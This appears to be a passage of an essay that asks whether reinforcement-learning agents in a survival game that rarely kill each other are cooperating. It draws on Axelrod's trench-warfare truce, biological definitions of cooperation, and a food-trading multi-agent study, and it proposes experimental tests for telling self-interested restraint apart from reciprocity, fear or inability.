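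Van Waveren, who programmed the bot, explains in *The Quake III Arena Bot* (2001) that a bot's character stays fixed during play, so its style and skill level don't change. It chooses items and weapons using scoring rules that people can read and edit, rather than a neural network. Another set of rules switches it between activities such as looking for items, fighting and retreating. During a game, the bot tracks things like its enemies' positions, and the program stores routes it has already worked out, but none of this changes how willing the bot is to fight.

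Van Waveren describes one procedure that resembles learning. Bots fight a series of duels, and the program replaces the settings of a low-ranked bot with a slightly altered blend of the settings of two high-ranked ones. But designers used this to tune the bots' preferences for items and weapons, and it did not run during ordinary games. Bots also came back to life after dying and scored points by killing, so they had nothing to gain from a truce.

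Even if someone really had found 16 motionless bots, peace would have been one of the less likely explanations. A low kill count is just as consistent with a frozen program, trouble detecting opponents or bad aim.

### What counts as cooperation

Many animals and microbes help each other by accident, so biologists have had to be careful with the word "cooperation". In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) define it as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit.

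West and colleagues give elephant dung as an example that fails this definition. Dung beetles benefit from it, but elephants would produce just as much without them, so the benefit is a by-product. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either, even though both gain. But if one species evolves to produce extra waste because this makes the other produce more in return, that would be cooperation under their definition.

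Under this definition, cooperation includes altruism, which leaves the helper worse off over its lifetime, but also selfish help, which eventually leaves the helper better off. Whether a behaviour counts as cooperation depends on why it persists now, which may differ from why it first appeared.

In reinforcement learning, training takes the place of natural selection. An agent trained on its own rewards will keep giving up some reward to help another agent only if it gets something back. To find out whether a behaviour is cooperation, researchers could change the game so that the other agent's benefit no longer affects the first agent's reward, and continue training. If the behaviour persists even though it loses the agent some reward, the benefit to the other agent was probably a by-product of something else.

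*Game theory in biology* describes a similar distinction. An animal that joins a flock reduces its own risk from predators and incidentally reduces its neighbours' risk too. Sometimes an animal also invests in a partner to get more of a by-product that the partner supplies anyway. The animal has little need to guard against cheating in either case, because the partner is already acting in its own immediate interest. With reciprocity, a partner does better by taking the benefit and giving nothing back, unless someone responds. An agent's reaction to a cheat is therefore some of the best evidence of reciprocity.

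### Live and let live in the trenches

The best-known example of reciprocal restraint between enemies comes from the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches often tacitly agreed to hold their fire, against their commanders' orders. *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, taken from Axelrod's 1984 book, bases its account of this "live and let live" system on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth. Ashworth collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division.

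Axelrod treated trench warfare as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On any one day, each side would do better by shooting, but the same small units faced each other for long periods, so an attack could bring retaliation later. If this is right, the restraint was cooperation, since it kept enemy soldiers alive and lasted because they held back in return.

An article at Good Authority, a political science website, disputes that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had done so in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. If the objection is right, the peace needs a different explanation. For example, if firing mostly exposed the soldier who fired, holding fire would have been safer even if the enemy never retaliated later. Each side's restraint would then have benefited the other only as a by-product.

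In the comments on a related blog post, *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), one reader replied that the critics had overlooked how long the game lasted, which was Axelrod's main point. But repetition alone does not create a prisoner's dilemma. If a soldier gains nothing by shooting on any single day, he does not need the threat of retaliation to hold back. Another reader suggested separating coordination, such as traffic signs, from cooperation, such as barn building. Drivers mostly keep to their side of the road because leaving it would endanger them, and a truce between soldiers who were safer not shooting would be similar.

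Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, notes that snipers and artillery attacked from time to time and the other side retaliated, but the fighting did not escalate. This does not fit a strict tit-for-tat strategy. If both sides always copied each other's last move, a single attack would lead to endless retaliation.

The retaliation is still fairly good evidence that each side's restraint depended on how the other behaved. Soldiers may have followed a more forgiving rule than tit-for-tat, or had other reasons to limit their replies. It is harder to tell from their behaviour whether they would have gained by shooting first, which Axelrod and the critics disagree about.

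### Trading food around a campfire

In a simulation, researchers can control one side and see how the other reacts. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) applies this method to agents that had learned to trade food. The agents could not fight, so the study does not directly test whether they would spare each other, but it offers unusually clear evidence of reciprocity.

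Four agents live on a grid with fruit in the two left corners and greens in the two right corners. At each step, they eat 0.1 units of whatever they are carrying. An agent earns 0.1 per step if it has only one kind of food and 1 if it has both. At night, an agent in the dark can lose up to 10 points in one step, so the agents gather around a campfire in the middle, usually with only one kind of food each. They have no trade command, but they can drop half a unit of food or pick up whatever is on their square.

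The agents trained with PPO, each using its own network with a memory layer. They learned to forage by day and shelter by night after about 10,000 rounds of training, then went about 45,000 more rounds without trading. In four of the five runs, they eventually split into two pairs. The partners stood on neighbouring squares, each dropped half a unit of food, and swapped places to pick up what the other had left.

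This is more complicated than it needs to be, since two agents could meet on one square and exchange food there. Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance protected the agents from cheats. To check, they took control of each agent in turn and made it cheat, either by taking back its own food after its partner had dropped some or by trying to grab its partner's food without offering any. In every pair, the partner took its food back.

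The agents guarded their food surprisingly closely, given what was at stake. An agent loses about 0.5 points of reward when a cheat takes half a unit of food, and gains about 4.5 from a completed trade. Garbus and Pollack suggest that agents guard their food this closely because doing so gives their partner a strong reason to offer something in return.

The trades therefore meet both parts of the definition of cooperation, because they benefit the partner and agents give food only as long as they get food back. But most agents had evidently learned how to deal with a particular partner rather than a general rule of helping anyone who helped them. When Garbus and Pollack kept the usual partners away from the fire, agents from different pairs sometimes traded almost as much as normal and sometimes not at all. An outsider could steal food from seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs stopped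 trading after a theft.

The behaviour in the fifth run was closer to appeasement. One agent regularly dropped some of its greens to lure a second agent away, then traded in peace with a third. When Garbus and Pollack controlled the first agent and stopped it from leaving this gift, the second agent got in the way of the trade. The first agent gave up greens, which benefited the second and kept it away, so this arguably counts as cooperation too, although of a less friendly kind. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten later runs with unequal amounts of fruit and greens.

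Garbus and Pollack also found giving that was not cooperation. When they removed the penalty for being out at night, agents sometimes dropped food they could never have eaten, and other agents picked it up. The givers lost nothing and got almost nothing back. Counting only gifts would make these agents look generous, just as counting only kills might make agents that cannot aim look peaceful.

### Tests for a survival game

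Researchers could use the same approach to find out why agents in a survival game rarely kill each other. The table compares four explanations. Under self-interested restraint, an agent holds back because attacking would lower its own return even if nobody retaliated. Under reciprocal cooperation, it holds back because its opponent does the same in return. "Fear" here means learned active avoidance, whether or not the agent feels anything. Inability covers agents that cannot see, reach or hit an opponent, and agents that have stopped using their weapon altogether.

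| Test | Self-interested restraint | Reciprocal cooperation | Fear | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare attack rates with an opponent in range and out of range | Lower in range | Lower in range, unless the opponent has attacked | Few encounters, but may attack during them | Similar in both, with few hits |
| Measure distance from opponents | No greater than chance | No greater than chance | Greater than chance | No greater than chance |
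| Insert an attacker | Fights back only if this raises its own return | Fights back, and may stop when the attacker stops | Flees | No effective response |
| Insert a harmless stranger | Holds back, even after more training | Holds back at first, but may learn to attack if killing pays | Keeps away at first, but may come closer after more training | No effective attack |
| Change the termination rule or kill reward so that killing pays, then retrain | Starts attacking | May stay peaceful if retaliation is costly enough | Keeps further away or strikes first | Little change until it learns to fight |
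| Offer a chance to help at a cost | Does not help | Helps those that help back | Helps only to buy off a threat | Tells us little |

Researchers could test for inability first, since an agent that cannot fight will look peaceful in most of the other tests. They could put the agent in front of a target it has a strong reason to hit, first a motionless one and then a moving one. An agent that hits both can fight, so something else must explain why it doesn't attack opponents.

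The attack rate should be the share of encounters in which the agent attacks, with each encounter counted once, because an agent's actions in consecutive steps are closely related. Even if an agent lets 20 opponents pass without attacking, its true attack rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 encounters, all without an attack.

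Distance also needs a baseline, because agents that follow the same safe zone end up near each other even if neither reacts to the other. One option is to pair an agent's recorded path with an opponent's path from a different game that had the same zone. If agents in the same game stay farther apart than these artificial pairs, they are probably avoiding each other.

Self-interested restraint and reciprocal cooperation can look identical until someone attacks. Researchers should insert an attacker that strikes once and then stops, to see whether the agent retaliates and whether it forgives. They should also reduce the agent's health by the same amount without an attack, for example through safe-zone damage. An agent that becomes aggressive after either kind of damage is reacting to its own injury and may not be responding to its opponent's behaviour.

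An unfamiliar opponent can also confuse an agent that trained only against copies of itself. If a peaceful agent freezes when such an opponent attacks, it may have learned never to hit back, or its network may just be reacting to something new. Training the agent with that opponent for a while would help distinguish these explanations, as would training a new attacker against the peaceful agent while keeping the agent's policy fixed.

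### What the tests say about the pacifist agents

Fanti reports enough to apply some of these tests to the two medium-competitiveness free-for-alls. In the game with only healing items, inability probably doesn't explain the lack of fighting, because the agents kept attacking empty space but nearly stopped attacking when an opponent was near.

The evidence is weaker in the game with boxes, where the agents attacked only when a box was in range. They hardly ever attacked empty space either, so we can learn little from comparing their behavior in range and out of range. They could hit a stationary target, since they broke boxes, but they may never have learned that the weapon was useful for anything else.

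Fear does not explain the agents' behavior well in either game, because they did not run away, although Fanti gives no distance measurements to confirm this. Fear explains the scattering in the team games much better.

Fanti did not insert an attacker or a harmless stranger, so the experiments did not test reciprocity. But the agents lacked much of what reciprocity requires. Their observations did not include whether another agent was attacking. The network Fanti describes, unlike those Garbus and Pollack used, also has no memory, so an agent could not compare its current health with its health a moment earlier. It could have picked up indirect clues, but it had no reliable way to tell an attacker from a peaceful neighbour.

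Fanti's comparison of the low and medium levels comes closest to a change of rules. The agents showed more restraint under the medium rules, as self-interest predicts, but Fanti trained separate agents for each level instead of retraining the pacifist ones under new rules.

The agents also never gave each other healing items. Overall, the evidence points to self-interested restraint, most clearly in the game without boxes.

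### When mutual restraint deserves the name

Some people would still call this cooperation, since both agents live longer because neither attacks, and either could break the peace at any time. Many researchers use the word broadly enough to include it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses "cooperation" first of all for behaviour that benefits someone else, whatever its explanation. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* notes that one definition in use requires individuals to act towards a shared goal, while West and colleagues prefer another.

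Holding back can also count as cooperation under the stricter definition. *Microbial Primer* (West and Griffin, 2024) includes bacteria that compete less for resources, for example by growing more slowly. Fanti's agents only refrained from doing something, but that does not rule out cooperation.

A stricter definition includes a temptation to cheat. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines cooperation as an action that costs the individual c and gives another individual a larger benefit b. Everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each individual would do better still by accepting the benefit without cooperating.

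West and Griffin describe an experiment that tests for cooperation in bacteria. Researchers grow a strain that produces something useful to its neighbours and a strain that does not, first separately and then together. If production is cooperative, the producers should grow better than the non-producers when the strains are apart, but worse when they are mixed, because the non-producers then benefit from the product without the burden of making it. West and Griffin add that the experiment has to take place where the trait is needed, just as nobody would study cooperative hunting in zoo animals that are fed every day.

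The same experiment would work with agents. Two restrained agents should earn more than two aggressive ones. An aggressive agent that meets a restrained one should earn more than it would have by holding back. Both agents also need to be able to reach and hurt each other, because otherwise the experiment can't test restraint.

If both results hold, mutual restraint is cooperation in which each agent gives up a gain from attacking, and something has to keep the agents from attacking anyway. Kehagias's grim players can be in this position when killing earns a reward. Each gives up a profitable shot because taking it would start a war. Calling their peace cooperation is reasonable, and it is useful because it marks the peace as one that depends on retaliation and could collapse if one side became unable to hit back.

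Fanti's medium-competitiveness duels would pass the first half of the experiment but fail the second. An agent can fight but has no reason to, because a kill ends the game. It gives up nothing by holding back, so this is not cooperation in the more demanding sense.

A better argument for the label is that the two agents share an interest. West and colleagues count some such cases as cooperation. In some species, for example, animals help raise young that are not their own because everyone in a larger group is safer or finds more food. An agent under Fanti's medium rules likewise does better when its opponent stays alive, so perhaps training taught it to spare the opponent for that reason.

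However, the same rewards could produce the same restraint with no other agent there to benefit. Suppose the game ended whenever an agent broke a particular red box. Agents should learn to leave the box alone, but that wouldn't be cooperation. To show that the agents had learned something about keeping each other alive, we would want to see them do more than avoid the one action that ended the game.

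Giving away a healing item would have been a good example of cooperation, and under the medium rules it can help the giver too. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safe zone has disappeared and both agents lose 1 point of health per step. One has 60 points left and the other has 20, and the healthier agent finds an item that restores 20. If it uses the item itself, the game still ends in 20 steps, when its opponent dies. If it gives the item away, the game lasts 40 steps and both agents earn more. Agents would have had to discover this by chance while standing close together. Fanti's agents always used healing items themselves as soon as they picked them up, which suggests that they had learned not to hit an opponent without learning to keep it alive.
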